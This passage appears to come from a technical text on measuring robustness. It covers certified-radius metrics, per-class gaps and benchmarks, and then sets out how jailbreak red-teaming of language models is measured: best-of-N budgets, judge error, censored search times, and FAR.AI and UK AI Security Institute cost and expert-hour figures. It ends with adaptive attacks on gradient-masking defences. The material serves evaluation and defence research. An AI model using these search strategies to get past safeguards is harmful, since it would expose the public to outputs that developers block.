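The experiments do not show whether these problems matter in practice. The digit and CIFAR-10 comparisons used 100 images each, and a comparison of ordinary with adversarial training used 60. For the digit classifiers, Giraudon and colleagues estimated each radius by trying up to 5,000 random directions, which can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. In the comparison of training methods, the mean radius tripled from 2.4 to 7.1, while the adjusted score rose sixfold. Lower prediction confidence in the adversarially trained network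 could account for the difference.

### Gains on easy inputs

The average certified radius has become a standard way to compare methods of training classifiers for randomized smoothing. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten claimed the best results so far with a network trained or designed for randomized smoothing. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius, without improving on earlier methods at every radius.

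The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly, so the radius grows very unevenly with p. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing, because smoothing can certify an input only if p is above one half.

A classifier that always gives the same answer can exploit this. Suppose a test set has two classes of equal size. The constant classifier has p = 1 on half of the inputs and p = 0 on the rest. A second classifier has p = 0.9 on every input, so its smoothed version is right every time. Sun and colleagues calculate the average certified radius of both for σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence:

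| Noisy samples per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples grows. Above 200 samples the constant classifier always scores higher, and at the usual 100,000 it scores about 1.9 against 1.3. With more samples, the provable radius keeps growing on the half of the inputs it classifies correctly, while the other classifier's score can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

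Sun and colleagues then built a training method that favours easy images. Partway through training, it discards images the network still handles badly under noise, and afterwards samples the easier ones more often. It also searches for noise that still causes errors on images the network nearly always gets right. The table compares this method with ordinary training on noisy images, using CIFAR-10. The last five columns show the share of test images that each smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated size.

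| Training | σ | Average certified radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy images | 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| Favouring easy images | 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% |

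The network in the last row has the highest average certified radius of the CIFAR-10 networks compared, although its training discarded 42% of the images and it classifies only 42% of the test images correctly. The network in the first row has the lowest average radius but classifies 81.3% of the test images correctly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the average certified radius. They acknowledge that the newer training methods certify more images at large radii, which is real progress for anyone who needs large radii. But the average does not show that this gain comes with worse robustness on harder images. In their example, a face recognition system could have a high average while consistently failing to learn some people's faces.

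### Differences between classes

Han and colleagues looked for such differences between classes in standard image datasets. They estimated how often Gaussian noise leaves a network's prediction unchanged, and plotted the results by class. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was markedly more robust on frogs than on airplanes, and a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. They also found similar differences on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

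An overall figure can hide a gap of almost any size between classes. With ten equally common classes, a model with 75% robust accuracy could score 75% in every class, and another with the same overall figure could score 82% in nine classes and 12% in the tenth. If the tenth class is "pedestrian", the second model is much more dangerous.

Testers could also group test images by contrast or lighting, which may reveal gaps that a table of classes would miss. Han and colleagues noticed that the least robust CIFAR-10 images tend to have neutral colours and an object that resembles its background, while the most robust ones have bright colours and strong contrast. They trained a small network to distinguish the two kinds using only the image, and it was right 92% of the time.

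These measurements count consistent mistakes as robust, so a per-class table should also give the accuracy for each class.

### Worst-case and random-change rankings

PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether models that withstand attacks also withstand random changes. It covers 229 models trained on seven image collections, with ten network designs and 13 training methods. The methods fall into four groups:

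- ordinary training;
- adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack;
- training on random changes, sometimes with extra weight on those that cause the largest losses;
- a hybrid called AT-PR, which looks for adversarial examples surrounded by large regions of other errors and trains on those.

Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with four attacks and probabilistic robustness with several types and sizes of noise. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD training is the standard form of adversarial training. KL-PGD searches for altered images that change the network's output probabilities the most, and CLP penalizes differences between the outputs for the original and altered images.

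| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | The same, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.68% | 95.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.63% | 94.9% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.63% | 94.7% |
| CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 99.53% | 94.5% |

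Adversarial training and the hybrid did better than ordinary training and uniform noise on both measures. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons and concluded that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free". The reverse does not hold, since training on uniform noise left robust accuracy at zero.

Among the networks that withstand attacks, the ranking for noise is almost the reverse of the ranking for robust accuracy. Of the six adversarial training methods and the hybrid, CLP has the highest robust accuracy but ranks sixth for noise up to 0.03. AT-PR has the lowest robust accuracy and ranks first for noise. But the seven noise figures span only 99.27% to 99.68%, while robust accuracy ranges from 44.0% to 49.1%. The noise figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

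The two measures also have different denominators. Robust accuracy is a share of all test images, but Zhang and colleagues average probabilistic robustness only over the images that each network classifies correctly. A network that gets the harder images wrong leaves them out of its own average. Multiplying by accuracy puts all test images back in and counts the misclassified ones as zero:

| Training | Noise up to 0.03, all images | Noise up to 0.12, all images |
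|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| CLP | 81.1% | 77.0% |

Ordinary training now beats every form of adversarial training when the noise is small, though adversarial training is still well ahead when the noise is large. Adversarial training is therefore a worse choice for someone who expects only small random changes, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in stability.

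Zhang and colleagues have a good reason for not treating a consistently wrong answer as robust, and they quote another paper's rule that the robustness of a misclassified input "should be 0". But counting such an input as zero penalizes the model for its mistake, while leaving it out of the average does not.

Their results seem to mix the two. They report that the PGD network's probabilistic robustness is 11.4 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. This comparison presumably counts all images, because the gap is possible with the 83.5% test figure in the second table, whereas a test figure of 99.63% would put the training figure above 100%.

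PRBench also reports the share of correctly classified images whose probabilistic robustness is at least 99%. With noise up to 0.03, this share is 89.8% for the network with ordinary training, although its mean probabilistic robustness is 97.64%. The network must misclassify the remaining 10.2% of images between 14% and 23% of the time, on average, when noise is added. For the PGD network, 98.0% of images reach the threshold.

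### What to report instead

A curve of robust accuracy against ε contains almost all the information in the summaries based on radii. If one model's curve is above another's at every ε, the first model is better by mean radius, minimum radius and robust accuracy. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how large the changes to inputs will be in use. Bastani and colleagues plotted such a crossing for two versions of LeNet trained on examples from different searches. Measured with the older search, one version was more robust at small distances and the other was slightly more robust near the limit of 20 levels.

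Measuring robustness at three or four values of ε is already much better than measuring it at one. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through 100 rounds of training meant to make it more robust, and measured its error probability on 50 test images. The network was mostly robust to changes up to 0.1 from the start. Its robustness to changes up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds. If they had tested only one of these sizes, their conclusion about whether the training worked would have depended on which one they chose.

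For randomized smoothing, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p, the share of an input's noisy copies that the network classifies correctly. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for their own sampling budget without running the network. For example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and 99% confidence, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p of at least about 0.81. The network with the highest average certified radius has an expected certified accuracy of 31.6%, the share of test images that reach this p. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, its expected certified accuracy is 36.5%.

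If a report has room for only one or two numbers, a low quantile is more informative than the mean. The 5% quantile is the radius that 95% of the inputs exceed, which is where the robust accuracy curve falls to 95%. In a test of 1,000 inputs, it is roughly the 50th smallest radius, so one unusual input hardly affects it. If the model misclassifies more than 5% of inputs, this quantile is zero, and the tester has to choose a higher quantile or report accuracy separately and take the quantile among correctly classified inputs.

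Every figure also needs a confidence interval, because another sample of test inputs would give a different result. The standard error of a robust accuracy a on N independent inputs is √(a(1 − a)/N), the same formula as for random changes at a single input.

| Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 inputs robust | 28% to 99% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |
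| 8,000 of 10,000 | 79.2% to 80.8% |

The first two rows use an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable for small samples. The 80% for the one-feature classifier is very weak evidence about inputs other than those five points. Per-group results can be as uncertain as the second row, because a test set of 1,000 images may contain only 50 from a particular group.

Means need confidence intervals too, and a few large radii can make them very wide. Model A's mean of 0.39 has a standard error of 0.29, so ten inputs are far too few to show that its true mean is higher than B's.

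A paired comparison is appropriate when two models are tested on the same inputs. Suppose one model is robust on 700 of 1,000 images and another on 720. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But if the second model is robust on 30 images where the first fails, and the first on 10 where the second fails, a paired comparison reduces the margin to about 1.2 points, and the difference is clear. Publishing the result for each input lets readers make this comparison.

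These intervals cover only the random error from sampling the test inputs. They do not account for errors the attack failed to find, or for differences between the mix of inputs in the test set and the mix the model receives in use.

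## Measuring how hard non-robust inputs are to find

Every useful classifier has non-robust inputs, but finding one can take anywhere from a single try to weeks of work. A tester can measure this effort in attempts, hours or money. This has become the usual way to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their inputs are texts of almost any wording and length, so a small ball around one input covers very little of what a user might type.

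For a language model, the wrong answer is typically a response that breaks the developer's rules, such as working instructions for a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a response from a model that would normally refuse. Red teaming is searching for jailbreaks and similar failures. The attack success rate is the share of goals the searcher achieves, and here a goal is usually one forbidden request.

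### What the tester has to specify

An effort figure is hard to interpret unless the tester states:

- the starting inputs or goals, such as images to alter or forbidden requests;
- the search strategy, such as random changes, PGD, an automated toolkit or human experts;
- the access to the model, which may be limited to its answers or include its internal parameters;
- the budget for each goal, in queries, hours or dollars;
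- the success criterion, including who or what applies it;
- the stopping rule, such as ending at the first success or always spending the whole budget.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) group these under three headings: what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from, and the conditions of the search. They found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

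A poorly chosen list of goals can make a measurement misleading before the search begins. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 requests, each meant to break the usage policies of companies that offer language models. Of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless. If a model answers the harmless requests, as it reasonably should, those answers still count toward the attack success rate. Comparisons between categories are also unreliable, because nobody has checked that the requests in one category are as extreme as those in another.

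### Success rate against budget

The one-feature classifier with its boundary at 0.6946 shows how the success rate depends on the budget. Suppose a tester randomly changes each of the classifier's five training points by up to 0.3 and stops at the first error. 49% of the changes from 0.7 cross the boundary, as do 0.9% of those from 0.4. Changes from the other three points cannot cross it.

| Attempts allowed per point | Expected success rate |
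|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 40% |

The rate levels off at 40% because the classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is 60%. Robust accuracy therefore reflects the result of a perfect search with unlimited effort, and the curve shows how quickly a particular search reaches that result. A search that moved each point straight towards the boundary would reach 40% in one attempt.

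If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, this gives 98% after 392 attempts. But the average of p over all goals is not enough to predict the curve. Suppose a tester has 100 goals. Against model A, every attempt at every goal has a 1% chance of success. Against model B, attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 never do.

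| Attempts per goal | Success rate, model A | Success rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal would find no successes against model A about 37% of the time, but otherwise could not distinguish the two models. With 392 attempts per goal, model A looks almost defenceless and model B almost perfect.

The ranking reverses for a searcher who wants success on any one goal. If the searcher works through the goals in random order, one attempt each, the first success takes 100 attempts on average against model A. Against model B it takes about 50 on average and never more than 100.

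### How counting rules change the result

Published comparisons have mixed budgets in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one, against the same language model. The 0.89 came from judging the most promising of 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 configurations of the model. The 0.31 came from judging a single response. The first figure measures how often any of 392 responses succeeds and the second how often one response does, so the gap does not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 altered requests that the established method produces along the way, and counting a goal as achieved if any of them works.

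They also repeated part of the experiment on two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests in every configuration. The one-shot rate, which counts a single response per request, stayed near 0.2 in nearly all configurations, but the best-of-49 rate varied much more. In the configurations where the best-of-49 rate was high, many requests had become less likely to succeed, but fewer had a success probability close to zero. This is a milder form of the difference between models A and B.

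A search method that gets many attempts should be compared with a baseline that gets just as many. One large study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal, but gave its baseline, the unmodified request, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, by repeating the original requests to the smaller Llama 2 model, and it reached a success rate of 0.83. On that model, the best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 ± 0.04, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different programs to judge success, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the sophisticated methods' apparent advantage could come from the extra attempts.

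Even with the same attempts and the same judgements, testers can report different rates. Suppose someone tries three attack methods once on each of five goals:

| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | success | success | – | – | – |
| Y | – | – | success | success | – |
| Z | – | – | – | – | success |

The share of successful attempts is 5 out of 15, or 33%. The best single method succeeds on 40% of the goals. For every goal, at least one method succeeds, so the share of goals achieved by any method is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for both the second and the third of these quantities in well-known papers.

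A tester who uses the same goals to choose the best method and to measure its success rate tends to overestimate that rate. If 20 methods each have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries them all on 50 goals, the best performer will succeed on about nine goals on average, instead of the five expected from its true rate. Measuring the chosen method on new goals removes this bias.

### Predicting the curve beyond the test

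Running thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so testers would like to extend the curve from a smaller test. The obvious method, estimating p for each goal and putting it into the formula above, predicts too few successes. Suppose a goal has a true p of 0.5%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 61%, and the estimate of p is then zero. The method would predict that no attempt will ever succeed, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is above 99%.

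Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how p is spread over all the goals. They assume that the values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. They fit both parameters to the number of successes for each goal. If S(n) is the success rate after n attempts per goal, their main prediction for a larger number N is

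S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a.

For example, if 70% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the formula predicts 88% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 10,000. The fewer goals have a p close to zero, the larger a is and the faster the curve rises. In one sentence, the paper mistakenly states that risk grows rapidly when a is small.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two language models and two automated judges. They predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Over the 12 combinations, their error averaged 1.7 percentage points (1.25 in the paper's introduction) and was about 6 points at most. The obvious method's error averaged 12.0 points. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the curves for two attack methods crossed, with one method having the lower success rate for a single attempt but the higher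 rate by 15 attempts.

The method can also run in reverse, to estimate how many attempts are needed for a 95% success rate. From tests with 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, but none of the true numbers is more than about two and a half times the 200 attempts tested.

Longer predictions depend heavily on the Beta distribution. It gives every goal some probability above zero, so the predicted curve always approaches 100%. If a system completely blocked some requests, its curve would level off lower, as the one-feature classifier's does at 40%.

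### Searches that end without success

Instead of fixing the budget, a tester can record how much effort each search takes to reach its first success. If an expert stops after ten hours without success, the tester knows only that the time to first success is more than ten hours. Statisticians call such a result right-censored.

Suppose we run ten searches, each limited to ten hours. Five succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours. Two stop early without success, after 2 and 5 hours, because the experts have other work. Three reach the limit. Averaging only the successful searches gives 3.8 hours, which is far too low because it leaves out the searches that hadn't succeeded when they stopped. Treating every search as if it succeeded when it stopped gives 5.6 hours, which is also too low.

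Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they use a survival curve, usually the Kaplan–Meier estimate. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) sets out the method. At each time when a success occurs, the tester calculates 1 − d/n, where d is the number of successes at that time and n is the number of searches still running just before it. The estimated share of searches still without success is the product of all these factors so far.

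| Hours | Still running (n) | Successes (d) | 1 − d/n | Estimated share still without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |

The search that stopped early at two hours counts only in the first two rows. The estimated success rate within ten hours is 57%, and the median time to first success is eight hours. These data don't determine the mean, because the last three searches might have taken eleven hours or a thousand to succeed.

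The estimate is sound only if the reason for stopping early is unrelated to how close the search was to success. If experts give up when a system seems especially hard to break, the curve makes systems look easier to break than they are.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to language models under attack, measuring time in conversation turns. It fits statistical models that relate events in the conversation, such as an abrupt change of direction, to the time to failure.

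### Errors in judging success

Testers rarely have time to read every response, so they use another program, called a judge, to decide which ones count as successes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is

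TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that correctly assesses 80% of each system's responses. The table adds the error rates calculated from their figures.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognized (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
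| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The second system looks clearly less safe, although the only difference is the kind of mistake the judge makes. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing both error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

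Such errors can reverse a ranking. In one cited study, a simple rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

False positives inflate the measured success rate much more when the tester counts the best of many attempts. Suppose a system never breaks its rules, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time. After 392 attempts per goal, the measured success rate is 98%, by the same formula that applied to model A. To guard against this, a tester can have a person check the response behind each reported success.

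If the tester knows both error rates for a system, solving the formula for α corrects the one-shot result:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

A measured rate of 40%, with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 2%, corresponds to a true rate of about 51%.

### Measuring the cost in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tried to measure how hard jailbreaks are to find. They tested four leading language models in July 2026, using an automated toolkit they built to combine known techniques into candidate jailbreaks. They tried each candidate on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They call a candidate universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. In one search they drew 1,000 candidates at random, and experts guided the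 choice of another 500.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expert guidance made the share of candidates that worked about 12 times as high for Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search strategy therefore changes the result a great deal, but here it did not change the models' ranking.

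The average cost is the total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues point out that this is not quite what an attacker would pay to find the first one, because many of the jailbreaks may be small variations on the same idea. Their second measure discounts these near-duplicates and models an attacker who works through the candidates one at a time. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If the candidate passes, the attacker tests it on on the order of a hundred requests to confirm that it is universal, and stops searching once one is confirmed.

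The short first test saves a lot of money. A candidate with a true success rate of 20% passes it only 6% of the time, while one with a true rate of 75% passes 97% of the time. Timm and colleagues also priced an attacker who skips this step. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, the three calculations give very different answers:

- $24 as an average per jailbreak found, according to FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026);
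- $206 to find and confirm the first one, with the short test;
- $954 without the short test.

All three are about the same model and pool of candidates. The summary also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report does not support this, because a jailbreak needs to work in only one area to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

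Where the random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues report the cost as censored, at more than $14,200. This figure is the same for all 12 combinations of model and area without a success, so it reflects the size of the test and can't be used to rank the models. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because their measure is an expected cost and a lucky attacker could pay much less. For example, if 1,000 random candidates all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool would work. At exactly 0.3%, an attacker would need 333 candidates on average, but would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100.

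A censored result also applies only to the search that produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's search, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that other researchers have found a jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

The automated judge may have caused the test to miss universal jailbreaks for biology. Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 responses, mostly from slightly older models. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The miss rate ranged from 11% for cyber requests to 33% for biological ones. If the judge also missed a third of the successes in the main test, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The effect can't be that strong for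 every attack, because experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The judge's measured error rates may be too low. The judge missed 28.5% of the successes according to the first round of human labels. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 responses where the judge and the human label disagreed, and changed 18 of the labels. They did not recheck the responses where the two agreed, so the review could only make the judge appear more accurate.

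### Measuring expert time

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, measures how long its experts have to work to find a universal jailbreak, meaning here one that works across a range of forbidden requests. The jailbroken model's answers must also be about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is stricter than requiring only that the model comply, since it can comply and still give a useless answer.

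The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes of expert time, and jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The attack on the first system used a weakness that was already public, while the second system required a new jailbreak. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

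UKTN (2025) described the change as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is a fair description of the two tests, but not of progress across the whole industry. The institute found that the time varied widely between companies, between types of request on the same system, and between closed systems and those whose parameters anyone can download. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of its red team gives times of about 30 minutes to about five hours for the latest models from different companies, and about 10 minutes for less well defended requests.

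The ratio of 40 is also very uncertain if each time comes from a single search. If a search is equally likely to succeed at every moment, single searches of 10 minutes and seven hours are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio of average search times anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second test needed a new jailbreak, which is separate evidence that the second system was harder to break. Running several independent searches per system, and including the unsuccessful ones as censored results, would give a much more precise estimate of the ratio.

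More capable systems were not noticeably harder to break. The institute used results from a public competition to compare the average success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on a test of scientific knowledge. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work a company has put into them.

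Later figures suggest that experts still need hours to find an input that defeats a well-defended system. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026 reprinted in The Star, reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test, so the two figures don't show a decline. A longer reprint in The Indian Express adds that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

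Expert hours are becoming harder to compare over time because experts can now automate more of the search. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who spends one hour setting up such a search and leaves it running for a week has used only one hour of expert time, so the tester also needs to record the number of queries and the cost of computation.

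## Checking whether the search was strong enough

When a search for errors fails, either there are few errors to find or the search is poor, and you can't tell which from the failure alone. Researchers who design defences (changes meant to make a model robust) have often mistaken a poor search for a robust model.

### How a poor search makes a model look robust

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give projected gradient descent (PGD) and similar attacks no useful direction, although errors remain within reach.

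Some versions of the traffic light classifier do this. As before, let s be the steepness with which its confidence p in "red" rises. The nearest error to the light (0.7, 0.3) is 0.2 away for every s, but the slope of the loss that PGD follows has size s(1 − p), which depends heavily on s:

| Steepness s | Confidence in "red" | Slope of the loss | PGD with a limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 | finds an error |
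| 10 | 98% | 0.18 | finds an error |
| 100 | 100%, less 4 × 10⁻¹⁶% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | can fail |

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it rounds the confidence in the last row to exactly 1. A program that computes the slope from this rounded value gets exactly zero, and PGD never leaves the starting point.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network classified 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. An attack that followed the ordinary loss reduced this only to 79.7%, but a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the first attack much more effective.

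Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can cause gradient masking:

- **Jumps.** "Thermometer encoding" turns each number in an image into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the number usually leaves the row as it was, so there is no slope to follow.
- **Randomness.** Another defence resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next.
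- **Very long computations.** Some defences put the image through many rounds of cleaning first. Over so many rounds, the gradient tends to shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

An attacker can work around each of these. For jumps, they run the real model but compute the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the jumps. For randomness, they average the gradient over many random choices. For long computations, they can approximate the cleaning stage or search only among images that it would leave unchanged.

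A search can also fail by stopping too soon. With steps of 0.01, PGD needs 20 steps to move the light (0.7, 0.3) to the boundary. After ten steps it has only reached (0.6, 0.4), and a tester who stops there will find no error.

Even a long search with good gradients can fail if it looks for the wrong kind of input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that adds noise to each image and rejects the image if its class scores shift unusually. PGD tends to produce errors with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop next to the decision boundary, where noise easily alters the prediction. The defence can recognize both, and its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images with the same scores as an ordinary image of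 another class, and took the noise into account. Their attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

This is an adaptive attack, one that someone designs for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

### Re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but did not prove it. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept their claimed robustness.

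By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To see whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated them all. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but before knowing the results. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

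| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% | 0.16% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the scores jump about and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. The designers had tested the defence with 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, which seemed to find errors only by chance. They then estimated the average slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This takes about two million evaluations per image, and it found an error for almost every one.

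The last two defences in the table did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. Thermometer encoding lowered accuracy because the network was trained against a weak attack and never learned to withstand a stronger one.

Such mistakes continued after 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found "only very small robustness" in a newer image classifier and again blamed the way researchers test their own defences.

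### What AutoAttack added

Before 2020, researchers who tested a defence with PGD had to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a bad choice made the defence look better. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same method with a different loss, which divides one gap between class scores by another, so that multiplying all the scores by 100 makes no difference;
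- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Several attacks are needed because different attacks succeed on different images, and a single attack can fail completely. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the first attack in the list left 89.5% accuracy and the second left 0%.

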